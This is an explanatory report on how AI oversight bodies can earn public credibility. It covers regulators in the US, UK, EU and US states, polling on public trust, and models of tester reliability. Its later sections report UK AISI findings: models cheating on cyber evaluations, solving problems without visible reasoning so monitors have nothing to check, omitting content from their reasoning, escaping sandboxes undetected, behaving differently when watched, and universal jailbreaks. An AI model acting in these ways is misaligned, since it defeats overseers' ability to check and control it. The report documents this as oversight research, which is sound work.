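# Building credible AI oversight bodies when the public doubts that regulators are competent

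## What AI oversight bodies do and why doubts about their competence matter

AI oversight bodies check the companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence. Some belong to governments and some are private. A few can fine a company, while others can only tell it what they found. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Britain and the United States announced the first government bodies for testing these models in November 2023. The European Commission followed with its own office in January 2024, and California and New York have since passed laws that give state officials a role in oversight.

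Regulators of older products have an easier job in one respect, because the public can more easily understand their tests. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, points out that the US road safety agency runs cars carrying crash test dummies into walls, analyses the data and shares them with the public. Anyone can see a crumpled bonnet, but very few people can tell whether a test of an AI model was a good one, so most people who hear that a model has passed have to decide whether to believe the tester. Many of them doubt that the tester knows enough, or is independent enough of companies and politicians, to be believed.

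### How testers check a frontier model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do. Testers first need access to the model. The developer normally keeps it on computers it controls and decides who else may use it and how. The most limited access lets outsiders send requests and read the answers, while fuller access lets them examine the model's internal workings. But if a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are downloadable, testers can get their own copy. The US government's testing centre assessed one such model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release in June 2026.

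Evaluators need more than access to test AI well. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) draws on an existing standard for outside evaluators to list what else they need: enough computing power to repeat and vary the tests, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, the methods and how the results appear in print. It calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. By that definition, an evaluator who fears losing access after a harsh report is not independent, even if nobody censors the report.

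The tests differ in scope. The UK's AI Security Institute studies cyber misuse (how far a model can help with an attack), safeguards (how well a model's protections prevent misuse) and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as intended). It also studies whether models could copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them. The American centre has a narrower mandate, which is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

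The results usually go to the developer, as well as to ministers and officials. The British institute says that its close work with companies helps it to support their safety decisions. The public may see very little. Under New York's new law, for example, a large developer must publish a summary of its own risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part, but it may redact trade secrets and security details. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* exempts the incident reports that the developer sends to the state from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028 the state will publish an annual report with the incidents anonymised and aggregated.

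The developer can always act on a result by delaying a release or adding protections. Whether anyone else can require this depends on which body holds the result and what the law allows that body to do.

An oversight body can be named on a test report without having controlled the test. A 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In all three joint exercises published by the international network of such institutes, the lead institutes also ran the models. Kenya's staff are named on the report, but it is unknown whether they could have repeated the test by themselves.

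### Who may do what in December 2026

Oversight covers several jobs that need different skills and powers. Advising means telling decision-makers what the evidence shows, and they may ignore it. Testing means running the model and recording what happens. Setting rules means writing down what developers must do or, where the rules are voluntary, what counts as good practice. Auditing means checking a company's claims against the evidence, which may involve running the model. Enforcing means imposing a consequence, such as a fine or a lawsuit, for breaking the rules.

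In the United States the federal tester is CAISI, a centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In autumn 2026 it took the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tests AI systems, gives advice and helps write voluntary standards, but its mandate gives it no power to order a test or stop a release. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it works through voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have signed such agreements. The standards work includes a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, on which NIST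 is taking comments until February 2027.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. It is not a regulator, and developers can release a model regardless of its findings.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal enforcement powers. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) describes it as the only authority that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can request evaluations, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It also leads the drafting of the code of practice for those providers, so it helps write the rules it enforces.

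California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in 2026. *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains that because the companies hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects reports of serious incidents, and the attorney general can sue.

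In September 2026 California added private auditors to this arrangement. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that new laws set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors. A third-party auditor is any organisation outside both the developer and the government that checks the developer's safety claims. An independent verification organisation is a private auditor that the state has licensed or approved to do this. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the task of these organisations as reviewing models for safety risks and recommending ways to deal with them, which is a much weaker power than forbidding.

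New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports from developers as California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but it also creates a standing office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. Developers fund the office and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The office, called DIGIT, has already opened registration for large developers, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

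The state's attorney general, who announced a dedicated AI unit in November 2026, handles most of the enforcement and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a misleading statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. The Act does not list releasing a dangerous model as a violation. It also does not provide for the state to test models itself, so New York's officials will mostly be judging what companies tell them.

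### Credibility, trust and legitimacy

People who say they "don't trust" an oversight body may mean different things. Technical credibility is the belief, among those who must rely on a body, that its technical judgements are sound and that it reports them honestly. Trust is a broader willingness to depend on the body, which also involves beliefs about its motives and what it is likely to do with its findings. Someone might accept every number a laboratory publishes and still not depend on it, because they expect the people who control it to keep it from testing models that could produce awkward results. Legitimacy is acceptance that a body has the right to decide, even among people who dislike the decision.

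UK AISI has technical credibility but not much of a claim to decide anything. Leading developers let it test their models before release, which suggests that they take its work seriously, although they may have other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. New York's DIGIT has a strong initial claim to legitimacy because an elected legislature gave it the right to make rules. But the governor announced its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), and it has no record yet by which outsiders could judge its technical skill.

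CAISI's credibility problem in late 2026 concerns its honesty. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had by then stopped publishing its research. ABC News reported that some critics fear officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president might bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The critics' fear does not depend on how skilled the centre's testers are.

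Two terms for this worry come from the study of older regulators. Capture means that a regulator or auditor serves the companies it oversees. The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and those companies, which many people think leads to capture. The same career can count both for and against an oversight body. UK AISI's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, one of the largest developers. Some observers will value that knowledge of how AI companies work, while others will wonder whether the officer is still loyal to OpenAI.

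### What a pass from a doubted tester is worth

Simple arithmetic shows why such doubts matter. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that a competent tester fails 90% of unsafe models, a weak tester fails 30%, and both pass every safe model.

If 100 of 1,000 such models are unsafe, the competent tester catches 90 of them and passes the other 10, along with all 900 safe models. Of the 910 models that pass, 10 are unsafe, or about 1.1%. The weak tester passes 70 unsafe models, so 70 of the 970 that pass are unsafe, or 7.2%.

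But the observer may not know which type of tester did the work. If the observer thinks both types are equally likely, the average number of unsafe models that slip through is 40, halfway between 10 and 70.

| Who the observer thinks did the test | Unsafe models that pass | All models that pass | Chance that a passed model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competent tester | 10 | 910 | 1.1% |
| A weak tester | 70 | 970 | 7.2% |
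| Either one, at even odds | 40 | 940 | 4.3% |
| A tester who passes everything | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The last row shows the fully captured tester, whose pass carries no information. The third row matters most here. Even if the tester is in fact competent, with the best equipment and staff available, an observer who doubts its competence is still left with a risk of 4.3%, almost four times what it would be if the observer knew the tester was competent.

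Doubt about the tester removes most of the test's value when evidence is weighed in the usual way, by how far it shifts the odds, even though the test itself is unchanged. A pass from a tester known to be competent divides the odds that the model is unsafe by ten, while a pass from the doubted tester divides them by only two and a half. On the logarithmic scale that statisticians use for this, 60% of the evidence is lost. The loss looks moderate in percentage points, since a pass lowers the risk by 5.7 points instead of 8.9.

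Improving the test does little to repair this. If the competent tester caught 99% of unsafe models instead of 90%, it would miss a tenth as many. But an observer who still gives even odds to the two types of tester would lower their estimate of the risk only from 4.3% to about 3.8%. If the test stayed the same but the observer had good reason to be 90% sure that the tester is competent, the estimate would fall to about 1.7%. The reasons have to be good, because if the tester is actually weak, the risk is 7.2%, and a successful publicity campaign would leave people calm about it.

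In this example, by contrast, a fail proves that the model is unsafe, whoever ran the test, because neither tester ever fails a safe model. (Real testers do raise false alarms, so real fails are less conclusive.) Doubts about competence therefore mainly weaken the reassurance that a pass gives, which is what a government usually wants from a test when it is about to approve a model.

An unbroken run of passes increases doubt about a tester's competence. Weak testers pass more models than competent ones, so each pass is slight evidence that the tester is weak. An observer who starts at even odds and sees a body pass 20 such models in a row should end up about 78% sure that it is weak. The models may all have been safe, but outsiders can't easily tell a careful tester that received only safe models from a careless one.

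### Four views of who should judge

People disagree about who should judge AI systems. Some favour an expert public agency that runs its own tests. Its head might have removal protection, a legal rule that an official can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Others would leave the decision to elected leaders, because the public can vote them out if they get it wrong. A third group wants the state to license specialist private auditors to do the checking, hoping they can hire and adapt faster than a government department. Others would rely mainly on the courts and on liability, a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. A company that released a dangerous model would then be liable for the resulting harm, whatever testers had said beforehand.

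## What the public doubts and what it asks for

Whoever judges AI models will need the public to believe them, and most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 67% of US adults surveyed between February 17 and 23, 2026 had little or no confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively". Slightly fewer, 59%, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), Pew surveyed 5,119 people, recruited by picking home addresses at random.

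Doubt about the government had risen by only five points since 2024, but the parties had changed places.

| Little or no confidence in | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The government, among Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| The government, among Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies, among Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| Companies, among Democrats | 59% | 65% |

Joe Biden was president in 2024 and Donald Trump in 2026. A change in government testers' competence is unlikely to have pushed the two parties in opposite directions, so a good part of each answer probably reflects people's opinion of the president. Even so, more than half of each party had doubts while its own side held the White House. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago's survey institute.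 In that poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans.

Americans are doubtful by international standards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on AI, includes a survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries by the polling company Ipsos in March and April 2025. In that survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, with Britain at 39% and Singapore at 81%. But that same spring, Pew found that 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. The change from "responsibly" to "effectively" may not explain the whole 13-point gap, because the surveys also differed in other ways, but neither number can be treated as a precise measure of American trust.

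### Knowledge, honesty, speed or will

Someone with no confidence in a regulator may think that its staff don't understand the models, would hide bad news, or work too slowly, or that the politicians in charge don't want to act. Pew's word "effectively" covers all of these doubts, so its 67% figure doesn't show which ones people hold. A few other polls are more specific.

The easiest doubt to find is about whether politicians have the will to act on AI. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), reported on a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on October 5, 2026. In that poll, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. A third of Republicans shared this view of the administration, so party loyalty doesn't explain all of the doubt.

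A poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, came closer to measuring fear of regulatory capture. It surveyed 1,928 adults in Britain in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion piece by one of the institute's directors, reports that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. Few people will tell a pollster that this doesn't concern them, so the figure probably overstates how many had it in mind before they were asked. In the same poll, 89% said it was important for AI regulation to be independent.

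Distrust of government information also extends well beyond AI. AP-NORC (2026), working with USAFacts, a publisher of government statistics, found that only 18% of Americans had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about inflation and the cost of living, down from 26% in 2024. People could distrust these figures because they seem dishonest or because they seem wrong. The OECD (2026) separated ability from conduct more clearly in a survey about governments' own use of AI. Across its member countries, 43% of people were confident that agencies would use AI to improve services, but only 35% expected fair treatment, 34% openness about the use of AI and 32% protection of their personal data. Nobody has checked whether people think about AI regulators in the same way, but if they do, better testers would address only part of their doubt.

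Polls offer less evidence on whether the public thinks regulators are too slow or know too little. In an AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too quickly, but that doesn't show whether they think regulators are slow. No major pollster appears to have asked directly in 2025 or 2026 whether the government's testers know enough to do their job.

The nearest question comes from the polling company Verasight, which surveyed 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19, 2026. It asked whom they trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic, the model's developer. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. Most of those with an opinion therefore trusted the government more, but they may have thought it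 more honest than the company without thinking it more expert.

### How many people want more regulation

Despite their doubts about the government, most Americans say it should do more to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, a period that includes Pew's survey. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The centre's detailed results show that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans held this view, and that 52% of all respondents wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation.

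The size of the majority depends on the question. A 2025 survey in Stanford HAI's report asked whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough, and let people answer "not sure". In that survey, 41% said it would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In Annenberg's survey, which offered "about the right amount" as a middle answer, 1% were unsure. Many of Annenberg's 65% may therefore not hold that opinion strongly.

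Some poll questions leave out entire approaches to AI policy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that, among 1,007 likely voters, majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach. Neither option clearly fits someone who would rather let victims sue.

Party matters less here than it does for trust. In November 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters what worried them more about the regulation of AI, and then about the regulation of business in general. Its *National AI Toplines* (2025) shows Democrats and Republicans up to 40 points apart on business in general but at most nine points apart on AI. Voters may not yet know where their party stands on AI. If so, the agreement could fade once party leaders take clear, opposing positions.

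### Why people who distrust the government want more of it

Many of the people who want more regulation also distrust the government. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), a report on an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California, found that 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. It also found that 59% did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centres. Since the two shares add up to 137%, at least 37% of the people surveyed must have held both opinions.

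*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) had already described this pattern in other fields. In its model, it is rational for people to want more control by officials they know to be corrupt.

Some people in the model are "civic" and the rest are not. Anyone can start a business, which earns its owner some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. A civic owner's business harms nobody. An uncivic owner's business costs society an amount *e*, which is greater than 1, through pollution, say, or dangerous goods. Let *u* be the uncivic share of the population. If anyone may open a business, the average business earns 1/2 and society's total gain is

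1/2 − *ue*

(leaving out a tiny bonus that the economists give to civic owners to break ties).

People can vote to require permits instead. The officials who issue them come from the same population, so a share *u* of them are corrupt, and no official can tell a civic applicant from an uncivic one. An honest official therefore refuses everybody. A corrupt official sells permits, and the bribe that brings in the most money is 1/2. Civic applicants refuse to pay it, while uncivic ones pay if their business will earn more than the bribe. A business opens only when a corrupt official meets an uncivic applicant who can afford the bribe, which happens with probability *u*²/2. Such a business earns 3/4 on average, so society's total gain is

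(*u*²/2)(3/4 − *e*).

This is never positive, because only harmful businesses open. But it can still be better than having no permits, as the table shows for *e* = 2.

| Uncivic share of the population | Gain without permits | Gain with permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 30% | −0.10 | −0.06 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 100% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

Once more than about 27% of people are uncivic, society does better with permits. In the bottom row, every official takes bribes, yet permits cut the loss by more than half because half of the harmful businesses can't afford the bribe. The economists sum up the attitude of people there as "Government is bad, but business is worse." These people would like even stricter control, since a total ban would eliminate the loss.

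In the model, regulation also increases distrust. Families do better to raise uncivic children when officials sell permits, because those children can pay and collect bribes, but civic children do slightly better when nobody needs a permit. A society therefore settles into one of two stable states, with either everyone civic and no regulation or everyone uncivic and heavy regulation.

### How well the explanation fits

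Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries using the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. Countries where more people distrusted others required more steps to open a business legally, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries.

Their results for individuals bear more directly on AI, because they separate distrust of companies from distrust of officials. Within the same country, people with no confidence in major companies leaned further towards wanting government to take more responsibility, by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. People with no confidence in civil servants did not differ measurably from anyone else in how much responsibility they wanted government to take. However, the effect of distrusting companies is small, and the question was about whether people or the government should take more responsibility for providing for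 people, which is quite different from safety regulation.

The economists call the evidence on public demand "consistent with, if not proving" the claim that distrust leads to regulation, since something else might produce both. The correlation between distrust and regulation also disappears among poor countries. To test whether regulation affects distrust, the economists looked at formerly communist countries, where the state suddenly gave up much of its control. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose by about 12.5 percentage points more there than in the richer OECD countries, as their model predicts. But the formerly communist countries also changed in many other ways that decade, which could explain the larger rise.

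Surveys differ on whether Americans think business is worse than government on AI. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all on data centres, 12 points more than said the same of the government, which fits the model. Pew's respondents doubted the government more than companies, but Pew asked whether the government would be effective and whether companies would be responsible. Americans could think, without contradiction, that officials have better motives than companies but are worse at getting things done.

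The model has no officials who are honest but can't recognise a dangerous product. That is a serious gap for AI, where people may doubt a tester's skill as much as its integrity. In the model, corrupt officials are useful only because they keep some harmful businesses out. An official who approved everything, through ignorance or because every applicant could afford the bribe, would leave society as it was without permits, and the largest AI developers could afford a very large bribe. If the model's logic holds for AI, distrustful people should want a regulator that can block products. There is some sign that they do, since 80% of Verasight's respondents supported giving the federal government authority to stop the release of an AI system found to pose a risk.

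### Whether distrust changes the choice of overseer

In two polls, more Americans chose independent experts than the government to oversee AI, which seems to fit the expectation that people who distrust officials would prefer private auditors or the courts. In spring 2025 Gallup asked Americans who should test the safety of AI systems before release, and let them pick more than one answer. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company developing each system. In October 2026 Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* reported which three bodies people most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration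 with 33% and AI companies with 21%. Another 17% trusted nobody on the list.

These answers support private auditors less strongly than they appear to, because "independent" is an appealing but vague word. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet "independent safety standards", even if that slows development, and 89% of Verasight's respondents backed independent third-party review before release. Respondents might picture a university laboratory, or a public body that ministers can't instruct. Gallup and Navigator did not ask about auditors whom the developer pays, which are common in other industries, and support might well be lower if they had.

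People also seem to separate who tests AI from who makes the final decision. If the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents wanted the government to have the final say, 16% wanted the companies to have it, and 35% were unsure. These answers are compatible with private experts running the tests, as long as a public authority acts on the results.

These polls did not list courts as a possible overseer, so there is much less evidence on them. General confidence in courts is low. In June 2026, 27% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court and 17% in the criminal justice system, compared with 20% for large technology companies and 9% for Congress (Gallup 2026). Gallup's list does not include civil courts, which would normally hear a lawsuit over harm from an AI model. Aghion and colleagues also found that courts follow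 more rigid procedures in countries with more distrust. Distrustful societies tend to have more formality in both regulation and courts, so they don't seem to use flexible courts as a substitute for regulation.

None of this evidence compares the choices of people who trust the government with those of people who don't, so it doesn't directly show how distrust affects choice. The closest attempt is a survey of 2,000 US adults by the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) examined how strongly people felt that somebody should monitor the most capable AI systems, and whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. Those who cared more about monitoring were more likely to choose a partnership of several countries or, by a smaller margin, the US government, and less likely to choose private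 firms. But trusting an organisation to run AI systems is different from trusting it to oversee them, and people who want monitoring don't necessarily distrust the government.

The most common answer in RAND's survey was "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues interpret this as having no opinion, though some respondents may have distrusted everyone on the list. In Verasight's polling, 56% gave no opinion on who should judge a model's safety. Together, these results suggest that a large part of the public has not decided who should oversee AI.

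## The case for a public agency that tests models itself

A public agency with its own testers could provide both the expert testing and the public final say that many of Verasight's respondents wanted.

Supporters of such an agency first argue that developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer has records of the training, has seen earlier versions fail, and can run the model with its protections off, while outsiders see what the company shows them. The company also makes money by releasing the model, which gives it a reason to interpret unclear evidence in the model's favor. A government that can't run its own tests has to take the company's word and may not notice when it needs a second opinion. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, in her office's *Jacobs,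 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

Supporters want this outsider to be a public body partly because the work involves secrets. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent, testers have to know what useful help would look like, and governments classify much of that knowledge. A legislature can also give a public body the right to demand access and to punish a refusal. And the agency answers, through ministers and parliament, to people who will never use the model but could be harmed by it. A private auditor answers mainly to its clients, and a court hears only the cases somebody brings.

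Private auditors could also do all this, since private contractors hold security clearances and a law could make developers give access to a licensed auditor. A narrower but much stronger argument for public testers is that somebody in government would still have to judge whether the auditor had done good work, which takes people who could have run the tests themselves.

### How a reputation becomes power

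Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, developed a leading theory of how agencies become influential in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a study of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to control the medicines market. In this theory, a reputation is a set of beliefs about an agency's abilities and duties, held by audiences such as companies, scientists, politicians and the press. The beliefs concern four things:

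- Performance: whether the agency gets results, such as keeping dangerous products off the market.
- Morality: whether it has decent aims and treats people honestly.
- Procedure: whether it follows the law and its own rules, even when they are inconvenient.
- Technical skill: whether its staff have the knowledge and methods that the work requires.

An agency can't always satisfy every audience. A quick approval might please patients and worry scientists.

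Reputation gives the FDA power over a drug company before the agency has decided anything. The company can't be sure how officials will rule, but it knows that a refusal would keep its drug off the market and that doctors and investors would take it seriously. So the company runs more careful trials, drops weak drugs early and asks officials what evidence they want. Carpenter calls this gatekeeping power. An agency may also have directive power, the ability to give orders, and conceptual power, the ability to shape the terms and methods everyone else uses, such as the standard phases of a clinical trial. A good reputation also makes politicians more willing to give an agency new powers and less willing to overrule it.

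An agency that can only publish its findings has little influence over companies if its testers are weak or the public doesn't believe its warnings. Suppose a company could repair a dangerous fault for £10 million, and would lose £40 million in sales if every customer believed a public warning about it. If the agency's testers find such faults 90% of the time and a share *b* of customers would believe the warning, the company's expected loss from leaving the fault alone is 0.9 × £40 million × *b*. Repairing the fault is cheaper once *b* is above 28%. With weak testers, who find only 30% of faults, *b* would have to be above 83%. If the law also let the skilled agency impose a £12 million fine when it found the fault, repair would be cheaper even if no customer believed the warning.

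Carpenter's theory also suggests that an agency that cares about its reputation may hide its mistakes. It may also delay good products, because the public notices the victims of a bad approval but rarely notices people who suffered while waiting for a good one. The FDA is an unusually strong agency with the legal power to refuse approval, so its history may be a poor guide to what a body without that power can achieve.

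### What UK AISI has tested and published

UK AISI is the best working example of a public tester, although it has no legal power over developers. Its director reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that its staff had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025 (Beaumont, 2025). Working with OpenAI and Anthropic, they found dozens of weaknesses in the models' protections against biological misuse, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get past a model's protections on a wide range of questions. In an exercise with the security company Grey Swan, they identified 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents.

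UK AISI publishes many of its results, including some that developers would probably prefer to keep private. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that two leading Chinese models with downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

It also gives away many of its tools. In April 2024 it released Inspect, software for running evaluations, and it has since added ControlArena, for experiments on keeping AI agents under control. Beaumont writes that governments, companies and academics around the world use these tools. Outsiders can therefore check some of the institute's methods even without the same access to a model. When other testers adopt its software, they also adopt some of its ideas about how to test, which gives the institute what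 Carpenter calls conceptual power.

### The Zero Energy test

In December 2026 UK AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into by itself. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute started building its own ranges because the public hacking puzzles it had used before were too simple and unrealistic.

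Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute took five months to design, build and secure the range with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but did not plant one in Zero Energy, so a model had to find a way in that they had not intended.

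The testers ran three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards off.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of how well it performs on this network. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. The two successful models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its ranges before. A model had first completed The Last Ones only in April. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

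The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because nobody was defending the network and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. In the next version, the institute plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately. By disclosing the error, the institute weakened the headline result but gave outsiders a reason to believe the rest of the report.

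OpenAI had already given both Astra models its highest rating for cyber risk, "Critical", and UK AISI's results supported that rating. An outside test adds most when it contradicts the developer, so these results are limited evidence of the institute's independence. Doubts about its skill also matter less here, because it warned about the models rather than clearing them.

### Models that are harder to monitor

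The next day UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a study of whether people can still tell what AI agents are doing. Developers often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads an agent's actions and the reasoning text it writes as it works. The study defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In May the institute's *Loss of Oversight*, based partly on 25 expert interviews, had warned that this kind of oversight could weaken. Institute staff then measured whether it was weakening in the models they tested before release.

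The testers started with mathematics problems that the models had to solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site ifeng, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. When a model works this way, a monitor that reads written reasoning has nothing to check. The testers also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words.

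In another experiment, the testers told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

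These experiments measured what models can do when told to, so they don't show how often models hide things in ordinary use. Even so, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than its authors had expected.

The study supports the case for a public agency because UK AISI could run the same tests on models from competing companies and publish the trend. A single developer may not have that access to its rivals' models. One model in the study appears only under the code name DERWENT, and the institute has not said who made it. Such secrecy may make companies more willing to hand over unreleased models, but it also stops the public from knowing which company a result concerns.

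The study found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, so even a public agency with full access could see them behave better than usual.

### Cost, speed and closeness to the companies

Running a test can be cheap, although critics say that a government can't afford to keep up with the AI industry. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs cost about $2,000 in model usage at the median price. Building the range took longer and needed scarce specialists, whom governments struggle to pay at industry rates. Computing costs can also be much higher in other tests. UK AISI has found that models often do better when testers let them use more computing power, so a cheap test may miss a dangerous ability. The institute has released a tool, optstop, that saves money by ending a test once its results are precise enough.

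An agency may also be too slow. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on November 17. The public didn't see the institute's results until December 1, about two weeks after the launch. A test that takes five months to build can also go out of date the first time anyone uses it. Both Astra models beat the Zero Energy test every time, so it no longer separates the best models from slightly weaker ones. Private testers also struggle to keep up. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release. A law could guarantee them more time, but it wouldn't make good tests any quicker to build.

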